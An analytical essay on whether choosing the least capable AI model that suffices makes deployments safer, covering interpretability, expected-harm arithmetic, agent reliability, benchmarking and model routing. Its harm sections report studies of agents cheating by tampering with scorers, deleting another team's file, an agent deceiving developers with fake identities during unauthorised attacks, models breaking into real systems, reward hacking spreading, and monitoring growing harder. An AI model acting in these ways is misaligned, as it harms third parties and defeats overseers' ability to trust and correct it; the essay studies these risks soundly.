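The set also changes little when a few records change. If K of n records differ, any tree within a given tolerance of the best stays within that tolerance plus 2K/n. If a bank corrected 100 of its 10,000 loan records, a tree within one percentage point of the best would still be within three points. This guarantee only limits how far a tree can fall behind the best one, and all the trees could become less accurate if lending conditions got worse.

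### Readable models and smaller models

The main safety advantage of a scorecard over a forest is that people can read and correct it. The two have almost the same surplus ability, but a loan officer can compare each line of the scorecard with what the bank knows about borrowers. If one late bill takes too many points off an applicant's score, the bank can reduce the deduction and work out exactly which past applicants would have received a different answer.

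In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score on any scorecard. They imposed the same requirement on CatBoost, so a complex model can meet it too. Prison staff could confirm this for a scorecard by checking the points themselves, but for CatBoost they would have to trust the training software or run tests.

A smaller language model isn't readable in this sense. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion adjustable numbers, and a larger version has about 70 billion. Nobody can follow a computation through eight billion numbers, so choosing the smaller model does little to help people inspect or correct it.

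Researchers have tried to make language models more readable by changing how they train them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which is about the same size as the smaller Llama. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They also added a layer near the end of the network that represents these concepts. The score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept raised or lowered it. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output without retraining the model.

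This makes Steerling-8B more readable than an ordinary language model but much less so than a scorecard. Part of each score can come from a channel with no human label, which carries whatever the library doesn't cover. The network that detects concepts in a text is also opaque, so a user might learn that a concept such as "debt" influenced an answer but not how the network detected it.

On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models on benchmarks. Those models were trained with two to 16 times as much computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. To isolate the layer's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

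In the same experiments, the larger models in the series identified concepts more accurately and relied more on the labelled concepts, so by these measures they were easier to understand. If this holds for other models built this way, a buyer who chooses the smallest model that suffices will get less surplus ability but also a model that is harder to understand.

### How much harm a model could do

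Because a smaller language model is about as opaque as a larger one, the case for calling it safer has to rest on what it does. Two quantities matter here: how often a model misbehaves and how much harm it does when it misbehaves. For n tasks,

> expected harm = n × p × h,

where p is the share of tasks on which the model misbehaves and h is the average harm each time. Supporters of the rule mostly argue that a weaker model has a lower h. It might still have a higher p.

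A review of Anthropic's risk report provides some support for the argument about h. In the report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that as of July 2026 its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well.

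If limited ability keeps the risk from some of the strongest models low, it should also keep the risk from weaker ones low. But the review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight and relied on Anthropic's own internal report, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also assessed the risk of catastrophe, so we can't infer from their conclusion which model would cause less everyday damage.

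A judgement that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

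Stronger models may also be harder to stop. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that overseeing the most capable models is becoming more difficult. If a monitor catches fewer harmful actions in time, the average harm per action rises.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes harm that takes considerable skill. Researchers asked models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to complete a simulated cybersecurity test. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software that other people depend on without authorisation. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate findings. It made unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block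 such attacks, so these rates describe what the models attempt, not what would happen in ordinary use.

A weak model can also avoid harm by failing to finish anything. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) had language models propose answers to physics and engineering problems, which a separate program checked. Some requests were impossible. One gave the masses of two orbiting stars as 36 and 29 times the Sun's and asked the model to verify that their "chirp mass", a quantity calculated from the two masses, was 50. The correct value is 28.1. A model could get a false certificate by quietly substituting two masses whose chirp mass really was 50.

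Across 25 impossible requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained two false certificates, Llama 3.3 70B one and Llama 3.1 8B none. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. All 25 of Llama 3.1 8B's runs ended without a verdict, and Vyas and Stoev conclude that a model too weak to be useful is also too weak to be dangerous. But the least-capable-model rule would never select that model, because it can't meet any reasonable performance requirement.

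Changing the checking program worked better than weakening the model. When Vyas and Stoev made the program take the masses directly from the request, neither of the larger models obtained a false certificate in 25 attempts.

### How often a model misbehaves

The most direct comparison of misbehaviour rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It covers 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

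OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8%. A company that chose Flash because it was weaker would have got far more cheating in these tests.

The comparison doesn't establish that being weaker makes a model cheat, because the two models come from different developers with different training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, according to Faisal. Among Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A developer's efforts to train cheating out of its models may matter more than how capable the models are.

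Strong models also cheat often in some settings. In July 2026 AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one set of programming tasks. A company can't assume that a model with a low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios will have a low rate in its own work.

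Comparing two sizes of the same model removes some of the differences between developers. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment that trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Cheating spread to these tasks more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which supports the case for weaker models. However, the researchers counted only successful cheating, so the smaller model may have been less inclined to cheat or worse at it.

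Some misbehaviour takes very little skill. For example, almost any language model that can use a website could submit a false tip about a crime through a police website. Choosing a weaker model wouldn't prevent this, but blocking the agent's access to the site would.

Breaking into computer systems takes more ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that couldn't break into computers would have done less damage after the same error.

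### Combining the two quantities

To compare two models, a company needs estimates of both p and h. Gray Swan counts every instance of cheating equally, so its rates estimate p but not h. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, gives a rough idea of how much the harm varies. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, and left the rest unrated. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to report dramatic incidents.

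Suppose a negligible or unrated incident costs nothing, a minor one $100, a significant one $1,000 and a severe one $50,000. The average incident then costs about $1,900, and severe incidents account for almost nine-tenths of the total cost. If a weaker model couldn't cause severe incidents, its average would be about $220.

Rounded for simplicity, these averages are $2,000 for the stronger model and $200 for the weaker one. If the stronger model misbehaves on 0.8% of tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, it would be expected to misbehave on 8 of 1,000 tasks and cause 8 × $2,000, or $16,000, in harm. The table shows how the weaker model compares at three rates of misbehaviour.

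| Weaker model's rate | Weaker model's expected harm | Stronger model's expected harm | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | $125,600 | $16,000 | Stronger model |
| 8% | $16,000 | $16,000 | Neither |
| 2% | $4,000 | $16,000 | Weaker model |

If each incident with the weaker model does a tenth as much harm as one with the stronger model, the weaker model is safer only when it misbehaves less than ten times as often. If it misbehaves at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8%, it does almost eight times as much total harm as the stronger model.

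Monitoring can change which model is safer. In the middle row, suppose a monitor prevents the harm from 90% of the weaker model's misbehaviour but only 50% of the stronger model's. The expected harms fall to $1,600 and $8,000, making the weaker model safer. But if the weaker model also makes 50 more ordinary mistakes per 1,000 tasks, at $500 each, they add $25,000 and make it the worse choice. The bank's performance requirement, u₀, may allow those mistakes despite their cost.

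Catastrophes are the hardest part to include. Suppose the stronger model also has a small chance on each task of causing a $100 million loss that the weaker model couldn't cause. In the top row, where the weaker model looks much worse, a chance of about one in 900,000 is enough to make the two models equal. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, a company would need about 2.7 million test runs without such a loss, and the tests would have to closely resemble real use.

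Few companies could run that many realistic tests. For routine harm, the bank can try both models on its own tasks, with the same permissions and monitoring, count how often each misbehaves, and estimate what the damage would cost. For catastrophic harm, it has to judge mainly by what each model can do, as METR did. A weaker model is therefore easier to defend when only the stronger one could cause a very large loss. If both could cause that loss, the one that misbehaves less often may be safer, even if it is more capable.

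## Deciding what is sufficient when the tasks are not fixed

The bank could test a scorecard against its requirement, u₀, because it had the three inputs that a Rashomon set needs: a dataset (one table of past loans), a loss (one way of counting mistakes) and a hypothesis space (a known kind of model to search). The bank would struggle to supply any of them if it wanted a general-purpose assistant that its staff could use for any work they like.

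### The missing inputs

No dataset represents the assistant's work, because employees may give the assistant emails and contracts this month and an unexpected kind of task next month. Professional evaluators face the same difficulty. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of test tasks, it saw how important it was to define the range of tasks it wanted to measure.

The choice of tasks can change which model counts as less capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores on this index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A bank following the rule would treat Fable as the less capable model for general work, but Astra as less capable for programming.

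The loss is just as uncertain, because people disagree about what counts as good work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded it by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their outputs had an employee submitted them. The estimated loss therefore depends on whether one counts the criteria met or the pieces Epoch would accept unchanged.

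The bank chooses from a short list of finished models and has no defined hypothesis space, meaning the set of all models it could have had. It can still list the available models that perform nearly as well as the best one on a given test. But without a defined hypothesis space, the Rashomon ratio has no clear meaning, so the bank can't use Theorem 6 to judge whether to expect a simpler model.

### Why the hardest task decides

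Suppose the bank nevertheless writes down a list of tasks and sets a requirement uₜ for each task t. If one model has to do them all, the rule becomes:

> minimise c(m) over the available models m, subject to Uₜ(m) ≥ uₜ for every task t.

If stronger models do every task at least as well as weaker ones, each task has a weakest model that suffices, and the rule selects the strongest of these. A small model might handle 999 of the bank's 1,000 tasks and still be ruled out by the remaining one. Adding a task can make the rule select a stronger model but never a weaker one, so with an open list the rule tends to permit only models near the top of the market.

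Few models may qualify when the list includes difficult tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of them, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 models completed fewer than 20%. If the bank's list included such workdays and required a model to complete 60% of them, only Fable 5.2 would qualify, even if every other task on the list were simple.

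Sometimes no model qualifies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round of Epoch's tests in which none of six models met the standard for employees. This can also happen when models have different strengths. A buyer who required both Astra's record score of 170 in mathematics and Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering would have to reject both models.

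One response is to restrict the list of tasks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents don't need every ability that benchmarks measure. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), researchers trained a model with only 350 million parameters specifically to call software tools. It passed 77.55% of their tests, far more than any model they compared it with. This supports narrow lists, although a model that fails more than one test in five would still be too unreliable for many jobs. The bank would also have to stop employees from using the assistant for tasks that aren't on the list.

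Another is to accept failure on rare tasks by setting a requirement for the average:

> Σ wₜUₜ(m) ≥ u₀,

where wₜ is the share of requests that involve task t. Suppose 95% of requests are routine, and a small model gets 98% of these right but only 20% of the others. Its average is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20%, or 94.1%, so it passes a requirement of 94%. This works if a failure on a rare request costs about as much as any other failure. If the rare requests are the ones about large transfers, a good average could hide most of the risk. The bank would also want the model to recognise requests it can't handle, so that an employee can take over.

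The bank could also use several models and save the strongest for hard requests, but it would still have to deploy the strongest one.

### How small losses grow in agents

A chat assistant's mistake may spoil one answer, whereas an agent's mistake can spoil a whole task. If a task has L steps, each step succeeds with probability ρ independently of the others, and any failed step ruins the task, the probability of success is

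> S(L) = ρᴸ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The first two rows differ by five points per step, which is the tolerance Semenova and colleagues used in their 2022 experiment. Over 20 steps, the difference grows to 53 points. A tolerance that seems reasonable for a single prediction can therefore be far too loose for an agent that takes many steps.

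It is safer to choose a success rate for the whole task first, then calculate how reliable each step must be. To succeed 90% of the time on a task of L steps, an agent needs a reliability per step of 0.9^(1/L). For 20 steps this is 99.5%, or one error in about 190 steps, and for 100 steps it is 99.9%, or one error in about 950.

Retrying relaxes these figures. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, give the probability of completing a task within K independent attempts as

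> P = 1 − (1 − S)ᴷ.

With three attempts, the agent with 94% reliability per step completes 64% of 20-step tasks and the agent with 99% completes more than 99%. If the bank needs a 90% chance of completion, each attempt has to succeed only 54% of the time. For a 20-step task, this lowers the required reliability per step from 99.5% to about 97%.

Checking each step can help more. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the agent can retry a rejected step once. An agent that gets 94% of steps right on each try then ends up with about 99.1% of steps right (0.94 + 0.06 × 0.9 × 0.94). Over 20 steps it succeeds 83% of the time, about as often as the 99% agent without a checker.

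Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone, so retrying can't correct a mistake. Siraj and Barbati calculate that with only one attempt, an agent that is 95% reliable per step has at least a 90% chance of success only on tasks of up to two steps. For an agent that is 99% reliable per step, the limit is ten steps. For longer tasks, they suggest changing the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step, instead of looking for a better model.

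Retries also help less when an agent keeps failing at the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. Three attempts per task would raise that rate to 87.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, but here they would raise it to only 62.5%, because retrying doesn't help on the tasks the agent always fails.

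### Agent reliability by task length

Siraj and Barbati measured these effects by running 15 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on the same two kinds of task. In one, the agent kept the running total of an order. In the other, it called tools to change customers' orders and sometimes to issue refunds. Each model attempted 15 tasks of each kind, with up to 150 steps per task. The table gives four models' reliability per step and the longest task each could complete with 90% probability in a single attempt.

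| Model | Order total, per step | Longest order task | Tool calls, per step | Longest tool task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 9 steps | 93.0% | 1 step |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 52 steps | 94.8% | 2 steps |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.9% | 112 steps | 97.1% | 4 steps |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 230 steps | 98.8% | 9 steps |

For a 40-step order, the rule could select the 8-billion-parameter model. For a 40-step tool task, none of the models would suffice. These limits are very uncertain because 15 tasks contain few errors. The 95% confidence interval for the largest model's reliability on orders extends down to 99.74%, where its limit would be about 40 steps instead of 230.

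Size was only a rough guide. On the tool task, Ministral 3 3B was estimated to be slightly more reliable than Qwen3 8B, though the difference was well within the margin of error. With free retries, small models saved energy on short tasks but wasted it on long ones. At 20 steps of the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used about a tenth as much energy per completed task as the largest model. At 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B because it failed so often.

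The formula ρᴸ was only an approximation. Several mid-sized models made their errors later than a constant failure rate would predict, and their success rates differed from the formula's by 30 to 45 percentage points at some lengths. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs and also found success rates below the formula's predictions. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long. The actual rate was 22.2%, perhaps because agents tend to persist with their mistakes. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks but declined steeply on long ones, so a buyer who tested only short tasks could have chosen the wrong model.

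The usual measure for the strongest models is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks unreliable.

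In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement. For instance, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

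A company usually needs more than 50% reliability, and the horizon for a stricter requirement is much shorter. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

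Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the horizon curve can't establish this. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, most of the remaining successes at long lengths come from the less risky tasks, so the curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs gives some evidence against a falling risk for five models, under assumptions the data can't verify. Until this is settled, a company can't safely estimate an agent's reliability on long tasks from tests on short ones.

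Human time is also an imperfect measure of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

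### Measuring performance on one's own tasks

A company that relies on public benchmarks to save effort may find that good scores don't carry over to its own work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that commonsense benchmarks unevenly predicted performance on practical language tasks that should require the same skills. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) gives several possible reasons for such gaps. Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and benchmarks often leave out how much answers vary between runs and how serious the worst errors are. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the better of two models on one task can be the worse on a similar task.

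A test score also depends on the prompt, the tools and the time the model has to think. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the contradiction between two cost comparisons to differences in such settings. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. A bank that made the same mistake might reject a small model that was good enough.

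Two systems with the same average success rate can also need different treatment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.64. A second agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other has a consistency of 1. Once testing has found the tasks the second agent fails, the bank can give them to employees, but the first agent could fail on any task.

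*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, because the final result isn't enough to judge the agent by. For example, an agent might pay the right refund without checking who asked for it.

Small tests easily make a weaker model look equivalent to a stronger one. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared a small and a large model on the same 40 agent tasks, with three versions of the instructions. With one version, the large model's success rate was 17.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 5 to 30), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A buyer who took "not significant" to mean "equally good" might have accepted a model that was as much as 30 points worse. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that very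 small tests could reliably distinguish models with seven billion parameters from ones with 70 billion, but not always models of similar size. Choosing the least capable model that suffices often requires comparing models of similar capability, where small tests are least reliable.

### A requirement for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to check refund requests against its orders and returns policy, then pay or refuse them. The shop estimates that nine in ten errors are minor, such as a wrong refusal that an employee later corrects, and cost $20 each. The rest are large payments to people who aren't entitled to them, and cost $320 each. The average error therefore costs 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $320 = $50. If the shop can afford to lose an average of $1 per request to errors, it can tolerate an error rate of 2%, so u₀ is 98%.

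This figure depends on the kinds of errors a model makes. If a fifth of a small model's errors involved large payments, its average error would cost $80, and it would need to be right 98.75% of the time.

If a refund takes six steps, 98% success requires about 99.7% reliability per step. The best model in Siraj and Barbati's tool task would complete about 93% of such refunds at its measured rate. The shop's own requests may be easier or harder, but given this figure, it should probably plan to check the assistant's work.

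The shop then draws a random sample of past requests and has experienced employees agree on the right outcome for each. It runs the candidate models on these requests, starting with the weakest, with the prompt and tools it intends to use. To call a model sufficient, the shop wants to be 95% confident that the model's true error rate is below 2%. It calculates how many errors to allow from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors in a sample. The last column of the table shows how often a model with a true error rate of 1%, which is good enough, would pass.

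| Requests tested | Most errors allowed | Chance that a model with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 98% |

With a test of 149 requests, the shop would reject most models of this quality and buy a stronger one than it needed. Finding the least capable model that suffices therefore takes a larger test than screening out bad models does.

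Suppose the shop tests the weakest candidate on 1,000 requests and it makes nine errors. The shop can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.6%, so the model is sufficient. If it had made 15 errors, its measured rate of 1.5% would still be under 2%, but the upper limit would be about 2.3%. The shop would then have to test more requests or move to the next model.

The requests must all be different, because an agent tends to repeat its successes and failures when it runs the same request again. Running 200 requests five times each therefore doesn't amount to 1,000 independent trials. Zhao cites a finding that in METR's data, an agent's runs of a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

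Working up the list also raises the chance that an inadequate model passes by luck. If ten candidates each had a true error rate of exactly 2%, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 40%. The shop can reduce this risk by testing the chosen model again on new requests.

The large payments need a separate check. The shop's estimate allows for them in 0.2% of requests, and the shop would have to see about 1,500 requests without one to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Having an employee approve large refunds may be cheaper. If this cut the cost of the worst errors from $320 to $100, the average error would cost $28, and the shop could accept an error rate of about 3.6%, which might let it use a weaker model.

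## Sending each request to the weakest model that can do it

A bank whose hardest task needs a strong model doesn't have to use that model for everything. With routing, it chooses among several models separately for each request. If Pₘ(q) is the probability that model m will handle request q correctly, and u is the lowest probability the bank accepts, the least-capable-model rule becomes:

> for each request q, minimise c(m) over the available models m, subject to Pₘ(q) ≥ u.

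Nobody knows Pₘ(q) in advance, so the bank has to estimate it. A predictive router does this from the request alone. A cascade has the small model answer first, then sends the request to a stronger model if the answer fails a check.

### Predicting from the request

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built routers that chose between GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much. They started with about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They then added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700 to collect. From such data, a router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer to a given request will win. It then applies a threshold, α:

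> use the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α; otherwise use the weak one.

A higher α sends fewer requests to the strong model. The bank could set α from its own costs. Suppose the strong model costs k more per request and an error costs V. If P is the probability that only the strong model would get the request right, escalating is worth the extra cost when P × V is at least k, so α should be k/V. With k at $1 and V at $50, the bank should escalate any request for which P is at least 2%. This calculation ignores requests that only the weak model gets right. Votes measure P imperfectly, because people may prefer GPT-4's answer even when both answers are correct.

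Ong and colleagues measured how many requests a router had to send to GPT-4 to close part of the gap between the two models' scores. The table gives the best router's result on each test.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Score with half the gap closed | Sent to GPT-4 to close half | Sent to GPT-4 to close 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 9.3 out of 10 | 8.8 | 13% | 31% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 81% | 75% | 35% | 70% |
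| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 75% | 34% | 63% |

Choosing at random would mean sending about 50% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4, and 80% to close four-fifths of it. Ong and colleagues measure their reported savings, of up to 3.7 times, against this random choice. The router that closed half the gap on MT Bench would cost about 14% as much as using GPT-4 for everything. Ong and colleagues describe its score of 8.8 as 95% of GPT-4's quality, but the figures imply that Mixtral alone scored about 8.3, which is already 89%.

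The routers did much worse on unfamiliar questions. When trained only on Chatbot Arena votes, they were close to random on MMLU and GSM8K. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, made them clearly better than random on MMLU. The bank would therefore need some graded requests of its own, and its router would be least reliable when employees started using the assistant for something new. Changing the models mattered less, since the same routers worked about as well on MT Bench with two pairs of models that were not in their training data.

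### Trying the small model first

A cascade has more to go on than a predictive router, because it can examine an actual answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built one for commercial language models. In their main example, the task was to read a financial headline and classify what it implied about the price of gold. A small scoring model, trained on headlines with known answers, rated the reliability of each answer from 0 to 1. The cascade worked as follows:

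1. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, answered. If its answer scored above 0.96, the cascade returned it.
2. Otherwise J1-L, another small model, answered. If that answer scored above 0.37, the cascade returned it.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 answered.

An optimisation program chose the models, their order and the thresholds to get the highest accuracy within a budget. With a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost, the cascade was 1.5% more accurate than GPT-4. This was possible because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right. Chen and colleagues also report savings of up to 98% while matching the best single model's accuracy. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that these figures come from different settings of the system and don't conflict. All the figures come from fixed tasks with thousands of labelled examples,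 which an open-ended assistant doesn't have.

The bank can derive a threshold for a cascade from the same costs as before. If g is the probability that the small model's answer is right, accepting it risks an expected loss of (1 − g)V. Escalating costs c_s, the price of the strong model. If the strong model is always right, the bank should accept the answer when

> g ≥ 1 − c_s/V.

If c_s is $1 and V is $50, the small model's answer must be at least 98% likely to be right. A scoring model is useful here only if about 98% of the answers it scores at 0.98 are right.

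Because a cascade pays for the small model on every request, it can cost more than using the strong model alone. If c_w is the cost of the small model, c_k the cost of the check and e the share of requests that escalate, the average cost is c_w + c_k + e × c_s. The cascade is cheaper when

> e < 1 − (c_w + c_k)/c_s.

If the small model and the check together cost a tenth as much as the strong model, the cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of requests escalate. If 20% escalate, the cascade costs 30% as much as using the strong model alone, and if 60% escalate, it costs 70% as much. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that small models frequently fail on complex tasks, which limits the savings because each failure triggers a full run of the large model.

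Later cascades use checks that need less training data. According to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, AutoMix has the small model verify its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading escalates when several models disagree. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) applies the idea to each step of an agent, escalating when the cheap model keeps producing output in the wrong format or repeats the same action a set number of times. These checks catch a stuck agent but can miss a mistake in a valid format, such as a refund for the wrong amount. The check also has to come before any action that can't be undone.

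### Routers and benchmarks since 2025

Researchers now compare routers on much larger collections of models and tasks. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) contains more than 400,000 records from 21 datasets and 33 models, and tests ten routing methods. *LatentRouter* (2026) extends routing to questions about images, with 11 candidate models on one benchmark and 17 on another. Both benchmarks record how well each model answered each question and what the model costs.

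No router is best in every setting. *LLMRouter* (2026) ranked eleven routers as cost was given increasing weight. On general language tasks, RouterDC ranked first when only quality counted but tenth when cost had the most weight. On image tasks, MLPRouter was near the bottom when only quality counted and became the best once cost had enough weight. A bank that changes the weight it gives to cost may therefore have to change its router as well as its threshold.

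Always using the largest model cost the most in these tests but gave only middling performance, because smaller models solved many of the requests it failed. A router can exploit those successes only if it can predict which requests the smaller model will get right.

### Small models for the repeated steps of agents

An agent that processes invoices may use a language model for the same few tasks, such as choosing a tool or filling in a form, thousands of times a day. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, researchers at the AI chipmaker NVIDIA argue that small models should do most of this work. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than ten billion parameters met this definition.

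They mainly argue that an agent's instructions already limit the model to a narrow part of what it can do, so a small model trained for that part would be enough. The program around the model usually accepts only one output format, and developers can cheaply train a small model to stick to it. Running a model with seven billion parameters also takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

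The paper describes how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The operator logs the agent's calls to the large model, removes sensitive data and groups the calls into recurring tasks. For each task, the operator picks a small model and trains it on the logged examples; 10,000 to 100,000 should be enough. The grouping may be more useful for the least-capable-model rule than the savings are, because it turns part of an open-ended workload into fixed tasks, each with its own dataset. The bank can then set a requirement for each task and test small models against it. It would still have to check the logged answers, since a small model trained on them will learn the large model's mistakes.

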